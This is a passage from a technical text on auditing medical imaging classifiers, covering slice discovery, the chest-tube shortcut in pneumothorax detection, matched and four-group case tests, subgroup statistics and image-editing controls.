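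The software then ranks the groups by how badly the classifier does on them, and a person or another program describes what the worst ones share. That description names an attribute, which has to pass a test of its own. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, define an error attribute by the condition

e(S with label y and the attribute) ≫ e(S with label y, without the attribute),

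where e is the error rate on a set of cases S. In words, among cases with the same true diagnosis, the classifier errs much more often when the attribute is present.

Suppose that a model misses 40 of 200 pneumothoraces (the figures are invented). The software returns a group of 25, of which the model missed 15. Someone looks through the 25 and notices that 20 have no chest tube and that 20 show a rotated patient. Both descriptions fit the group equally well. To choose between them, the investigator labels all 200 cases:

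| Attribute | Missed when present | Missed when absent |
|---|---|---|
| No chest tube | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 140 (7%) |
| Rotated patient | 24 of 120 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

Only the missing tube is an error attribute. Rotated patients are common in the group because they are common everywhere.

### A performance gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. One suspected cause was that breast tissue casts shadows on the lungs, but a later investigation dismissed that explanation. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used slice discovery to look for another.

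They trained pneumothorax classifiers on CXR14 and on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, using one image per patient and equal numbers of men and women. They repeated the training with ten random splits of the data. They took the vectors from the classifier's internal numbers, which an extra layer condensed to 128. They trained that layer on the same diagnostic task so that it would keep the information relevant to the score. They grouped patients with and without a pneumothorax separately to keep misses apart from false alarms.

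To rank the groups they used the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the classifier's score and yᵢ is 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. A pneumothorax with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.64, so a high B means poor performance. No operating point is involved. Because a small group can look bad by luck, they resampled each group repeatedly and picked as worst the one whose B remained highest at the low end of its range.

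The proportion of images with chest tubes in the worst groups differed from the average, which pointed to the known shortcut. (According to the article's text, tubes were more common than average among the badly scored pneumothoraces and less common among the badly scored cases without a pneumothorax. A tube shortcut would produce the reverse, so this is probably a mistake.) The classifiers' scores are clearer evidence, because they were consistently higher for images with a tube, in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

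Tubes were also unevenly distributed between the sexes, so a model that relies on them could favour women in CheXpert and men in CXR14. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a tube, so the model would raise more false alarms in men. Among CheXpert patients with a pneumothorax, the shares were nearly equal. In CXR14, 49.5% of the men with a pneumothorax had a tube, compared with 42.8% of the women, so the model would find a larger share of the men's cases.

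Olesen and colleagues tested this on CheXpert by comparing the AUC for men and women. The difference was significant with the natural mix of tubes (p < 0.001), but not on test cases chosen so that men and women had tubes equally often (p > 0.1). They concluded that the tube shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weaker than the p-values make it look. The ten divisions draw on the same pool of patients, so they are not independent experiments, and a difference may exist even if it isn't statistically significant. The best and worst groups also differed in which other diseases the patients had, and nobody tested whether those diseases explained part of the gap. The tube labels may also be unreliable. They came partly from people without medical training, and by those labels, under half of the CXR14 pneumothorax cases had tubes, whereas Oakden-Rayner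 and colleagues found tubes in 80% of theirs.

The same search on atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, turned up a possible cause that was new to the researchers. They noticed cables from heart monitors in the images and, though not experts, labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst groups. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the worst group had cables, compared with 10% of the best. Among patients with it, 50% of the worst group had cables, compared with 99% of the best. This pattern would appear if the model used cables as a shortcut and gave images with cables a higher score. But the researchers did not repeat the comparison of men and women with cables balanced, so cables remain only a possible explanation for the gap in atelectasis.

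Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, later tested whether slice discovery could find blind spots they had planted. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to chest radiographs, each more often when the patient had an enlarged heart, and trained a classifier on the images. When they grouped the test cases only by whether the lines were present, they missed a much larger accuracy gap caused by the tag. A version of Domino found groups whose difference in accuracy matched that gap, although it had no labels for either mark.

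On unaltered radiographs, the same method found groups with an accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Sorting the radiographs by the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other diseases, produced no group with accuracy that low, and the groups the method found did not correspond closely to those attributes. An investigator with these results has good evidence of a blind spot but cannot say what kind of image it affects.

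### Putting a group into words

Some methods use radiologists' written reports to name a blind spot. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) takes the average vector of the pneumothoraces a classifier caught and subtracts the average vector of those it missed. The difference points towards whatever the caught cases had more of. Software then searches a collection of radiology reports for the 100 sentences that best match this direction. For the CXR14 classifier, several of them mentioned chest tubes. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the sentences without any images and proposes attributes on which the classifier may depend. Software then scores every image for each attribute and compares the classifier's accuracy on images with and without it.

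For pneumothorax, accuracy was about 98% with a tube and 31% without. But Ghosh and colleagues also list an accuracy of 60.3% for an ordinarily trained classifier on pneumothoraces without tubes. The two figures without tubes may differ because text matching sorted the images in the first comparison and tended to put the hardest cases in the group without tubes. Both figures show a serious weakness, but an investigator shouldn't quote the size of such a gap until people have labelled the tubes.

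The method depends on what the text contains. Radiologists write about tubes but have little reason to mention a side marker, so the method may miss shortcuts of that kind. Ghosh and colleagues partly address this by giving the language model the data stored with each file. For a mammogram classifier, this revealed a 10% difference in accuracy between images stored under two brightness conventions that radiologists would not mention in a report.

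Liu, Bhatia and Fetit bring reports and file data into the search itself. Their framework, from February 2026, needs only black-box access. A published model, BioMedCLIP, turns the image, the report and the file data into vectors, and the software joins these and groups them with Domino. To explain a group, it compares the reports of misread images with those of correctly read images that have the same diagnosis. Each word t gets the score

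D(t) = μ_err(t) − μ_ref(t),

the difference between its average weight in the two sets of reports. The weight rises when a word is frequent in a report and falls when it is common across all reports, so "tube" can score highly but "the" cannot.

They tested the framework on three kinds of planted failure. For each kind, they trained small classifiers 100 times on radiographs from a Boston hospital. In the first, medical devices were correlated with the absence of a pneumothorax. In the second, side views made up 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart. In the third, 30% of the abnormal frontal images had the wrong label. The table shows precision at ten, which is the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the planted failure. The last row gives the share among all misread images, without grouping.

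| Information used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and file data | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and file data | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| File data only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| No grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Grouping helped a lot with side views, but the file data record the view, so the search already had the answer in its input. The devices are more like the chest-tube problem, and the gain for them was modest, from roughly five images in ten to six in ten. With wrong labels, most combinations did no better than unsorted errors. Using all the inputs at once was never the best choice. The figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because each run could produce up to five groups and the researchers reported the one with the highest precision, which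 an investigator can't identify without knowing the planted answer.

The words describing the groups were more accurate than the groups themselves. They included "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. The word for the wrongly labelled frontal images was "portable", which makes sense only to someone who knows that portable radiographs are usually frontal. The researchers compared these explanations with the failures they had planted, but no clinician judged them.

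### Descriptions that fit but are wrong

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people draw the right conclusion from a group of images found by software in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. Some groups came from Domino, some from a method called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers collected other images that matched each description and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

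Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about one description in four would have led an investigator to look for a problem that didn't exist or was smaller than it seemed.

When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 images on display, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all the discovered groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because software that looks for errors may pick out the misread photographs of skis on snow and leave behind the many that the model read correctly. The three students who saw each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. Radiologists might do better with radiographs, but they would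 be looking at the same kind of biased selection.

The same four researchers had developed PlaneSpot. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), they built artificial images, trained models with known blind spots on them, and found that PlaneSpot matched or beat existing methods in many cases. But Domino did better when people had to interpret the groups. Recovering a planted blind spot evidently differs from helping someone describe a real one, so comparing tools on planted blind spots is not enough to choose between them.

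The images in some groups may share no visible property. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that a classifier's own vectors can omit the cause of its errors, because training teaches the classifier to discard differences irrelevant to the diagnosis. They instead group radiographs by spatial frequency, the balance of broad shading and fine detail in an image. Blur, noise and processing all change this balance. For fluid around the lung in CXR14 images, the AUC was 0.645 in their worst frequency group, but between 0.82 and 0.87 in every group sorted by age, sex or view. They found no obvious visual or demographic difference that explained results like this.

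However, the worst slice is less coherent than the comparison implies. Its AUC matches the one Halimi and colleagues report for their outliers, which include all the groups with fewer than ten images. Those images are all unusual, but not necessarily in the same way. In another hospital's data, performance on the outliers was better than average for two of the three diseases. The result could prompt an investigator to check the scanner settings and image processing, but they would have to look at the small groups one by one to find a cause.

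Newer methods are designed to avoid unnamed groups by starting from things that have names. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works on classifiers that predict named concepts and then derive the diagnosis from them. Any systematic error in such a model must come through the concepts, so the software can change a concept, measure how the diagnosis changes, and group the errors by the concepts responsible. The method has limited use because most medical classifiers aren't built this way. *GH-ESD* (2025), which is for models that locate or outline objects, proposes patterns and then tests statistically whether each one affects performance.

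Searching many groups is also likely to produce false leads. If a model misses 20% of cases of every kind and the software forms 50 random groups of 20 images, there is about a four in five chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 40% or more. Olesen and colleagues used resampling to guard against small groups that had high error rates by chance. Bissoto and colleagues used a stronger safeguard by forming their groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another.

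### Failures missing from the data

Slice discovery can't find a blind spot if the images being searched contain no examples of it. For example, if a hospital's test set includes no patients with a new type of pacemaker, grouping its images won't reveal that the model misreads those patients' scans. The people who use the model may notice the errors first.

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, built an early system for collecting people's reports of a model's failures. They paid online workers to look at the mistakes of a model that detects eyeglasses and explain in a sentence why each had happened. Their system, Deblinder, extracted key phrases from the 163 answers and placed phrases with similar meanings near each other on a map. A developer could name a suspected failure, attach the answers that supported it,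 and test it by finding more images of that kind or by editing an image and running the model again. The display showed the percentage of these tests so far that had come out as expected.

Ten people with experience in machine learning tried the system. Seven of them suspected glasses with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected dark lenses. The researchers then retrained the detector with several hundred images of the most commonly suspected types. At almost every training set size, it did better than a detector given a similar number of ordinary extra images, although the benefit shrank as the training set grew. This result supports the suspicions as a group but doesn't confirm any one of them.

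Cabrera and colleagues point out that users' accounts are not proof, because they leave out the correct cases and the stated reason may be a coincidence. For example, the people with clear frames whom the model misread might all have worn them low on the nose. The researchers thought radiologists could write such accounts for X-rays but did not try it. A hospital could keep a simple version in a spreadsheet, with a row for each hypothesis and columns for supporting cases, contradicting cases and tests so far.

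Another way to look beyond the available images is to alter them. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, which uses a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to plan and run tests on altered images. The user first tells it what the classifier is for and where it will run. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 kinds of alteration to apply, such as blur, rotation or a change in brightness. The software runs the tests on a tenth of the images by default, and the language model writes up the results and suggests changes to the training. An audit takes about ten minutes on a laptop and costs around 50 US cents.

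In the main demonstration, the user said that rural clinics would photograph skin with smartphones. In ModelAuditor's tests, modest changes in brightness cut a melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, and the classifier did best with centred, slightly enlarged lesions. Kuhn and Buettner then checked the training images and confirmed that most were well lit and centred. On a separate collection of less tidy photographs, the AUC fell by more than 15%. That collection differs in lighting, framing and background, so the drop confirms that the classifier is fragile but doesn't show which difference caused it.

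The written summary also wrongly warned that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. A sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half, and even the original 0.59 means missing about two in five. Anyone who uses such a tool should check its written claims against the figures it reports.

Kuhn and Buettner report that, in a manual review, the language model's choice of performance measures fully matched an expert checklist. The match is less impressive because they had written the model's instructions from the same guidelines. They also retrained classifiers with the suggested changes. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, one network's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 87.1% to 95.3%, compared with 91.8% for a standard set of image alterations. On chest radiographs from another source, the same type of network's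 AUC rose from 0.748 to 0.777, barely above the 0.775 reached with the standard set.

The list of alterations limits what ModelAuditor can find. It covers differences in how equipment captures and stores an image, and erasing a random rectangle is the closest it comes to removing an object. None of the alterations adds or removes a chest tube, so an audit of the pneumothorax classifier would probably have missed the shortcut.

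## Testing a hypothesis on real cases chosen for the purpose

To test whether a model relies on chest tubes, an investigator needs radiographs that show a tube without a pneumothorax or a pneumothorax without a tube. Archives contain few such films, so someone has to search for them. Their advantage over altered images is that nothing in them is artificial. However, patients with a tube also differ from patients without one in other ways, and a careless choice of cases can make those differences look like the effect of the tube.

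### Four groups of radiographs

Sorting radiographs by whether they show a pneumothorax and whether they show a tube gives four groups. Suppose an investigator collects 100 of each and counts how many the model flags as pneumothorax (the figures are invented):

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90 flagged | 54 flagged |
| No pneumothorax | 38 flagged | 6 flagged |

The model responds to both the pneumothorax and the tube. If it responded only to the pneumothorax, the two figures in each row would be about the same, and if it responded only to the tube, the two figures in each column would be about the same. The tube adds 36 percentage points in the top row and 32 in the bottom row. The 95% interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) extends about 11 points either side of each difference, so chance is a poor explanation for the tube's effect.

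Radiographs that show a tube or a pneumothorax, but not both, can separate the two explanations. A pure tube detector would miss a pneumothorax without a tube and report one when there is only a tube, while a pure pneumothorax detector would get both cases right. The two detectors would give the same answers on radiographs that show both or neither.

Collecting both decisive groups helps because each has a different weakness. The model might miss untreated pneumothoraces because they are small. Size can't explain false alarms in patients who have a tube but no pneumothorax. However, the reason for the tube, such as fluid around the lung or recent surgery, might have raised their scores. Reliance on the tube would explain both results, while any other explanation would need one reason for the misses and another for the false alarms.

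Because the investigator chose the size of each group, only the rates within each group apply outside the test. In the example, 144 of the 188 flagged films (77%) show a pneumothorax, but that share would be much lower in a hospital where pneumothorax is rare. The investigator should also use one film per patient, because ten films of the same patient with the same tube are much weaker evidence than films of ten patients.

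### The original chest-tube figures

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues filled in only part of this table. They tested a public copy of CheXNet, a network trained on CXR14. A radiologist on the team sorted the test images with a pneumothorax by whether they showed a tube. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without.

Each figure depends on which healthy films were used in the comparison, and the paper doesn't specify them. If all three figures used the same healthy films, the overall AUC would be the average of the other two, weighted by the number of pneumothoraces in each group. As 80% of the pneumothoraces had a tube, that average is 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91, not the reported 0.87. Splitting the healthy films by tube wouldn't give 0.87 either, unless tubes were very common among them. Perhaps some films were included in the overall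 figure but not in the other two. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is too large to dismiss, but we can't tell from these figures how the model scored healthy lungs with a tube, which is half of the decisive evidence.

The paper also reports that the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, was 0.90 with a tube and 0.60 without. Most of this gap could come from the difference in patient numbers. If the same false alarms counted against both groups, the larger group would have the higher value even if the model detected the disease equally well in both. With four times as many treated cases as untreated ones, a value of 0.90 for the treated cases would correspond to about 0.69 for the untreated ones.

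### Gaps that no shortcut caused

The same team measured hidden stratification in two other collections, where the gaps in performance were unrelated to treatment. Among 643 hip fractures, a model's sensitivity was 0.981 overall but 0.900 for subtle fractures and 0.911 for fractures through the neck of the femur. In MURA, a public collection of limb radiographs that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal, the AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for limbs with metal hardware and 0.76 for worn joints. The original labels had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal, so the model had learned from many wrong labels.

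Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons why a model may do badly on a subset of cases: the cases are rare, their labels are poor, their signs are subtle, or they lack a shortcut that helps with the other cases. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reprints a later version of the study, in which the team confirmed on everyday photographs that rarity and wrong labels can each reduce performance.

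All four reasons could apply to untreated pneumothoraces. The team expected the model to do better on treated cases partly because there were more of them and their labels were more accurate. A gap between treated and untreated cases is therefore consistent with the shortcut hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Cases with a tube and a healthy lung are a stronger test, because rarity, poor labels or subtle signs of disease would not by themselves make a tube raise the score there.

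### All four groups in one collection

In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested another public copy of CheXNet on 6,258 radiographs of patients lying down. Two medical students had recorded whether each radiograph showed a tube and whether it showed a pneumothorax, and had measured the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall.

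| | Tube | No tube | Share without a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax under 1 cm | 446 | 170 | 28% |
| Pneumothorax 1–2 cm | 341 | 107 | 24% |
| Pneumothorax over 2 cm | 295 | 117 | 28% |
| No pneumothorax | 627 | 4,155 | 87% |

The article gives 285 for large pneumothoraces with a tube, but its totals add up only if the figure is 295. Only 1,021 of the films, about one in six, belong to the two decisive groups.

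The treated and untreated pneumothoraces in this collection were similar in size. Of those without a chest tube, 43% measured under 1 cm, compared with 41% of those with one. Doctors often leave small pneumothoraces untreated, but a tube also shrinks the pneumothorax it drains, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

Rudolph and colleagues then calculated how often the model scored an untreated pneumothorax above a healthy lung with a tube. This frequency, the AUC, was 0.59 for pneumothoraces under 1 cm, 0.48 for those of 1–2 cm and 0.55 for those over 2 cm. It was highest for the smallest pneumothoraces, whereas it should have risen with size if size were the main problem. When they compared treated pneumothoraces with healthy lungs without a tube, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.88.

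An AUC near 0.5 here means that a tube, or something that accompanies tubes, raised the model's score about as much as a pneumothorax did, so the model may still have been able to detect a pneumothorax. Rudolph and colleagues also tested it on 563 films without tubes, taken of patients standing up in the emergency unit. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for trainee radiologists and 0.84 for trainees in other specialties. The model apparently had some ability to recognise a pneumothorax, and tubes in the healthy patients were enough to cancel it. The comparison between the two tests is rough because the patients and their posture were different.

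The reference diagnosis is the weakest part of the study of patients lying down. The students judged the films without CT, and a trainee radiologist reviewed only the doubtful 10–20%. Small pneumothoraces are hard to see in patients lying down, and a patient with a tube is more likely than most to have a residual one. Some of the "healthy" lungs with a tube may therefore not have been healthy, which would lower the AUC even if the model used no shortcut. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because even if half of those lungs contained a hidden pneumothorax that the model scored like an untreated one, an AUC of 0.72 would fall only to about 0.61.

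None of the three comparisons that Rudolph and colleagues made on these films kept the tube constant, with a tube in every patient or in none. Such a comparison would show directly how well the model detects a pneumothorax when the tube provides no clue. Their results are still considerably better evidence than the original figures, because they include the healthy lungs with a tube and account for size. Both studies tested copies of one design trained on one collection, so neither can replace a test of whatever product a hospital is using now.

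### Matching for size

At another hospital, untreated pneumothoraces may well be smaller than treated ones. The earlier comparison of commercial software with CT showed that small pneumothoraces are easier to miss, so an investigator has to compare treated and untreated cases of the same size.

Take the 200 pneumothoraces from the invented example, and suppose that their sizes were as follows:

| Size | Detected with a tube | Detected without a tube |
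|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 of 20 (80%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Large | 74 of 80 (93%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| All | 90 of 100 (90%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

Most of the treated cases are large and most of the untreated ones are small, so the bottom row mixes the effects of the tube and of size. To separate them, the investigator pairs each treated case with an untreated one of the same size and discards the rest. That leaves 20 small pairs and 30 large ones. At the rates in the table, the model would detect about 44 of the 50 treated cases (88%) and 34 of the 50 untreated ones (68%). Matching reduces the gap from 36 points to 20, so size accounted for nearly half of the original gap.

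Matching removed half of the cases, and the 95% interval for the remaining gap now runs from about 4 to 36 points. The tube also makes much more difference to small pneumothoraces than to large ones, which can't be seen from a single matched figure. It makes sense that the model would rely on the tube most when the edge of the lung is hard to see. This difference by size is more useful for a hospital to know than the average.

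The investigator has to measure the size of each pneumothorax on the film the model received, because one that was large on admission may be tiny after a day of drainage. Broad size categories can also make the treated and untreated groups look matched when they aren't. For example, the untreated cases labelled "under 1 cm" may be mostly 3 mm deep and the treated ones mostly 9 mm.

The same method works for age, posture or type of scanner, but each added factor makes matching cases harder to find. With many factors, it is usually better to keep all the cases and use a statistical model to estimate each factor's effect while holding the others constant. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025), for example, a mammography classifier was more likely to miss areas of distorted breast tissue, even after the researchers had allowed for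 breast density, race and age. Neither method can adjust for something that nobody has recorded, such as the image properties by which Halimi and colleagues grouped their radiographs.

Comparing two films of the same patient controls for many unrecorded factors. A patient whose lung has fully expanded often has one film taken shortly before a doctor removes the tube and another shortly after. The patient's age and scars are the same in both, and the X-ray machine probably is too. If the score drops after the tube is removed and the lung looks unchanged, the tube is the most likely reason. If the lung partly collapses again after removal, the score should rise, so an investigator who overlooks a few such cases will underestimate the tube's effect.

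### Where to find the cases

The decisive groups are uncommon, and each way of finding them favours some cases over others.

| Where to look | How the choice can mislead |
|---|---|
| Words in radiology reports | Finds what radiologists noticed and thought worth mentioning, so obvious cases are too common |
| Procedure codes | Finds treated patients, but the code doesn't guarantee that the tube is visible on a particular film |
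| Device labels in public collections | The labels may be wrong, which usually makes the effect of the tube look smaller |
| Other hospitals | Different scanners and patients can pass for an effect of the tube |

Reports are the easiest place to start. A search for "pneumothorax" will return many reports that rule one out, so a person has to read the results and check the films. More seriously, the search can't find a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed. The test then covers only disease that people can see, and the model may look safer than it is. Radiologists also often leave out findings that make no difference to the patient. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that this is why the labels for worn joints were so poor.

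Selecting cases by procedure code avoids relying on the radiologist's choice of words. The removal of a tube also has a date, which the investigator can use to find the before-and-after pairs. But codes can't identify untreated patients, so the investigator would have to find those cases through reports. The treated group might then include faint pneumothoraces while the untreated group contained only obvious ones. It is safer to draw both groups from the same kind of source.

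Other hospitals can supply rare combinations, provided that each hospital contributes to all four groups. If the untreated cases come mainly from one hospital and the treated ones from another, an investigator can't separate the tube's effect on the model from the hospital's. Shared collections may also lack the films an investigator needs. For the Stanford part of the hip-fracture study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues left out every film with private details burnt into the image. This was a sensible way to protect patients, but it meant that nobody could use the remaining 81 hips to test whether burnt-in text affects the model.

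Whatever the source, the investigator must select the films without looking at the model's scores. Untreated pneumothoraces picked from a list of the model's misses would seem to confirm that it misses them, even if it detects most others. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to mark the relevant subsets when they assemble a test set. Later investigators would then have much less searching to do, at least for the subsets the developers anticipated.

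### The Challenge Dataset

A community hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, tried a version of this on a product it was considering. The product, from an outside developer, flagged chest radiographs with any abnormality so that radiologists could read those first. The developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) assembled 410 chest radiographs, made up of the 250 most recent in the archive, which they treated as a random sample, and 160 chosen to be difficult.

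| Films | Number | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent films | 250 | 75.2% | 67–82% |
| Poor quality | 40 | 80.0% | 56–94% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% | 36–69% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% | 27–73% |
| A single finding | 20 | 50.0% | 27–73% |
| Pneumothorax with a tube | 20 | 60.0% | 36–81% |
| Pneumothorax without a tube | 20 | 60.0% | 36–81% |

The most important result was on the ordinary films, where sensitivity was about 21 points below the developer's figure and specificity, at 82.9%, was about 10 points below. The product showed further weaknesses on the difficult films. In a radiologist's review of selected cases, one notable miss was an obvious pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency). Three models that the team had trained on public data for comparison also missed it.

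In the chest tube test, the product detected 12 of 20 pneumothoraces in each group. The test was too small to rule out that the product relies on tubes, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about -30 to +30 percentage points. The test also included no healthy lungs with a tube. And because the product flags any abnormality, it could get a film right by responding to fluid or a broken rib instead of the pneumothorax.

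Sanayei and colleagues chose the number of films to distinguish a model with the expected sensitivity of 95% from one below the minimum they would accept, which they set at 80%. The calculation gave 37 abnormal films, which they rounded up to 40. That is enough to check one sensitivity, but they had split the 40 in half, and comparing two groups takes more films.

A rough formula for comparing two groups is

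n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where n is the number of cases in each group, p the average of the two rates and d the smallest difference worth detecting. It gives an 80% chance of noticing a difference of that size, using the usual 5% standard of significance. For an average sensitivity of 60% and a difference of 20 points, n is 16 × 0.24 / 0.04 = 96. With 20 in each group, the Mississauga test could reliably have detected only a gap of about 44 points.

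The approach is a practical way for a hospital to check a product before buying it. The group takes about 40,000 chest radiographs a year, so its 410 films are about 1% of a year's work. Sanayei and colleagues estimate that radiologists who noted suitable films as they came up would have collected over 80% of the set in six months and 96% in a year. They did not check the estimate at other sites. A hospital with a specific suspicion would do better to drop some of the categories and spend the effort on the four groups.

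### Three errors in six hips

In the hip-fracture audit, a handful of cases was enough to indicate that the model does worse on hips with abnormal bones, but not how much worse. The model erred on 10 of 400 hips, and three of those errors were among the six hips with abnormal bones. An error rate of 50% based on six cases has a 95% interval from about 12% to 88%, so the true rate could be a few times the overall 2.5%, or the model could be wrong about almost every such hip.

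The auditors did no significance tests, but the counts are enough to run one. Given ten errors and six abnormal hips, Fisher's exact test calculates how often three or more of the errors would land among those six hips if errors fell at random. The probability is p ≈ 0.0002, or about once in 4,600 audits, which would normally be treated as conclusive.

The p-value confirms nothing here, because the errors used to calculate it also suggested the group. The reviewer looked through ten errors for anything they had in common, and would have noticed osteoporosis, a rotated pelvis or a catheter just as readily as Paget's disease. If there were 500 unrelated features a reviewer could have noticed, each as rare as abnormal bone, the chance that at least one would produce a p-value this small by luck would be about 10%. Nobody knows the real number of features, so the p-value can't be corrected for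 it. Abnormal bone is still a good clue, since a radiologist would expect deformed bone to cause errors, but the evidence for it has to come from other hips.

Subgroups from a prepared list cause a milder version of the problem, because their number is known. The hip audit reported results for 15 of them, by sex, age and type of fracture. If the model had no real weakness, testing each at the 5% standard would have given a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, of at least one false positive. This figure is only approximate because the subgroups overlap. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the standard by the number of tests, so each subgroup would need p below 0.05/15 ≈ 0.003. It guards against false positives but makes real weaknesses easier to miss, especially in small groups. An investigator who names one hypothesis in advance and tests it on new cases doesn't need the correction.

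### Whether to report small subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concede that it would be reasonable to doubt the statistical reliability of subgroups this small, but they say their purpose was to look for possible sources of unexpectedly poor performance, not to show a statistically robust effect. Some readers would prefer that auditors not publish findings of this kind at all.

The reply justifies publishing the finding. If auditors waited to report each weakness until they had enough cases to prove it, rare weaknesses would stay hidden the longest, and other hospitals with such patients could not add their own cases. But the auditors don't apply this reply consistently. The summary of their article lists an increased error rate on abnormal bones among the barriers to safe deployment without mentioning the six hips, and many people will read only the summary. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*,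 a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers routinely report sensitivity and specificity for subgroups, along with their intervals. The summary could have done this in less than a line by adding "3 of 6, interval 12–88%, found by reviewing the errors."

Liu and colleagues ask for confirmation in a large enough sample. The size needed depends on the result the investigator hopes to get, and confirming a serious weakness takes few cases. Suppose the investigator collects 20 new abnormal hips and decides beforehand that three or more errors will count as confirmation. The model will make that many errors about once in 80 attempts if its true error rate on such hips is its usual 2.5%, and about four times in five if the true rate is 20%.

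Clearing the model takes longer. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3/n,

which is the highest error rate that n cases without an error still allow. To rule out a rate above 5%, the investigator needs about 60 abnormal hips and not a single error. In the audit, 6 of 400 hips were abnormal, so finding 60 would mean looking through some 4,000.

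The team already had about that many. The 400 hips came from a set of 4,577 that were not used to train the model, which left 4,177 for a confirmatory test. If abnormal bones were as common in these as in the 400, about 63 hips would have them. The real number is probably lower, because half of the 400 had fractures, compared with about one in ten of the rest, and the patients in the 400 were on average ten years older than those in the full set. Even a third of the 63 would have been enough for the 20-hip test, though someone would have had to look through the remaining films for deformed bones without knowing the model's answers.

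## Testing by covering, removing or adding marks on the image

Even when patients with and without a chest tube are well matched, they differ in other ways. A paired test avoids this problem by running the model on the same patient's image before and after adding or removing the suspected mark, then comparing the outputs. The patient, the disease and the scanner stay the same, so each patient serves as their own control.

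The test needs only black-box access, and it doesn't depend on rare films, because the investigator can paste a tube into any radiograph in the archive. Its weakness is that an edit can leave a seam or a patch of odd brightness, and the model may respond to that instead of the mark.

Occasionally, investigators can test the effect of a mark without editing the image. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a test of a skin cancer system approved for sale in Europe. Investigators compared the system's outputs before and after the patient's skin was marked with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and found that the system relied partly on the ink. This is rarely possible with radiographs, because a second exposure just for a test would give the patient needless radiation.

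### Edits and their controls

Every kind of edit changes more than the suspected mark, so the investigator also makes a control edit that disturbs the image in the same way without adding, removing or covering the mark.

| Edit | What else it changes | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the mark | Creates a flat patch with sharp edges, and may hide disease underneath | Cover an equal area elsewhere, over similar tissue |
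| Cropping the mark off | Enlarges the rest when software resizes the image, and removes everything else near the edge | Make the same crop, then paste the mark back in |
| Pasting a mark in | Brings in brightness and grain from another image | Paste in a patch of equal size from the same image, without the mark |
| Swapping marks between two images | Does the same to both images | Swap patches of equal size from elsewhere |

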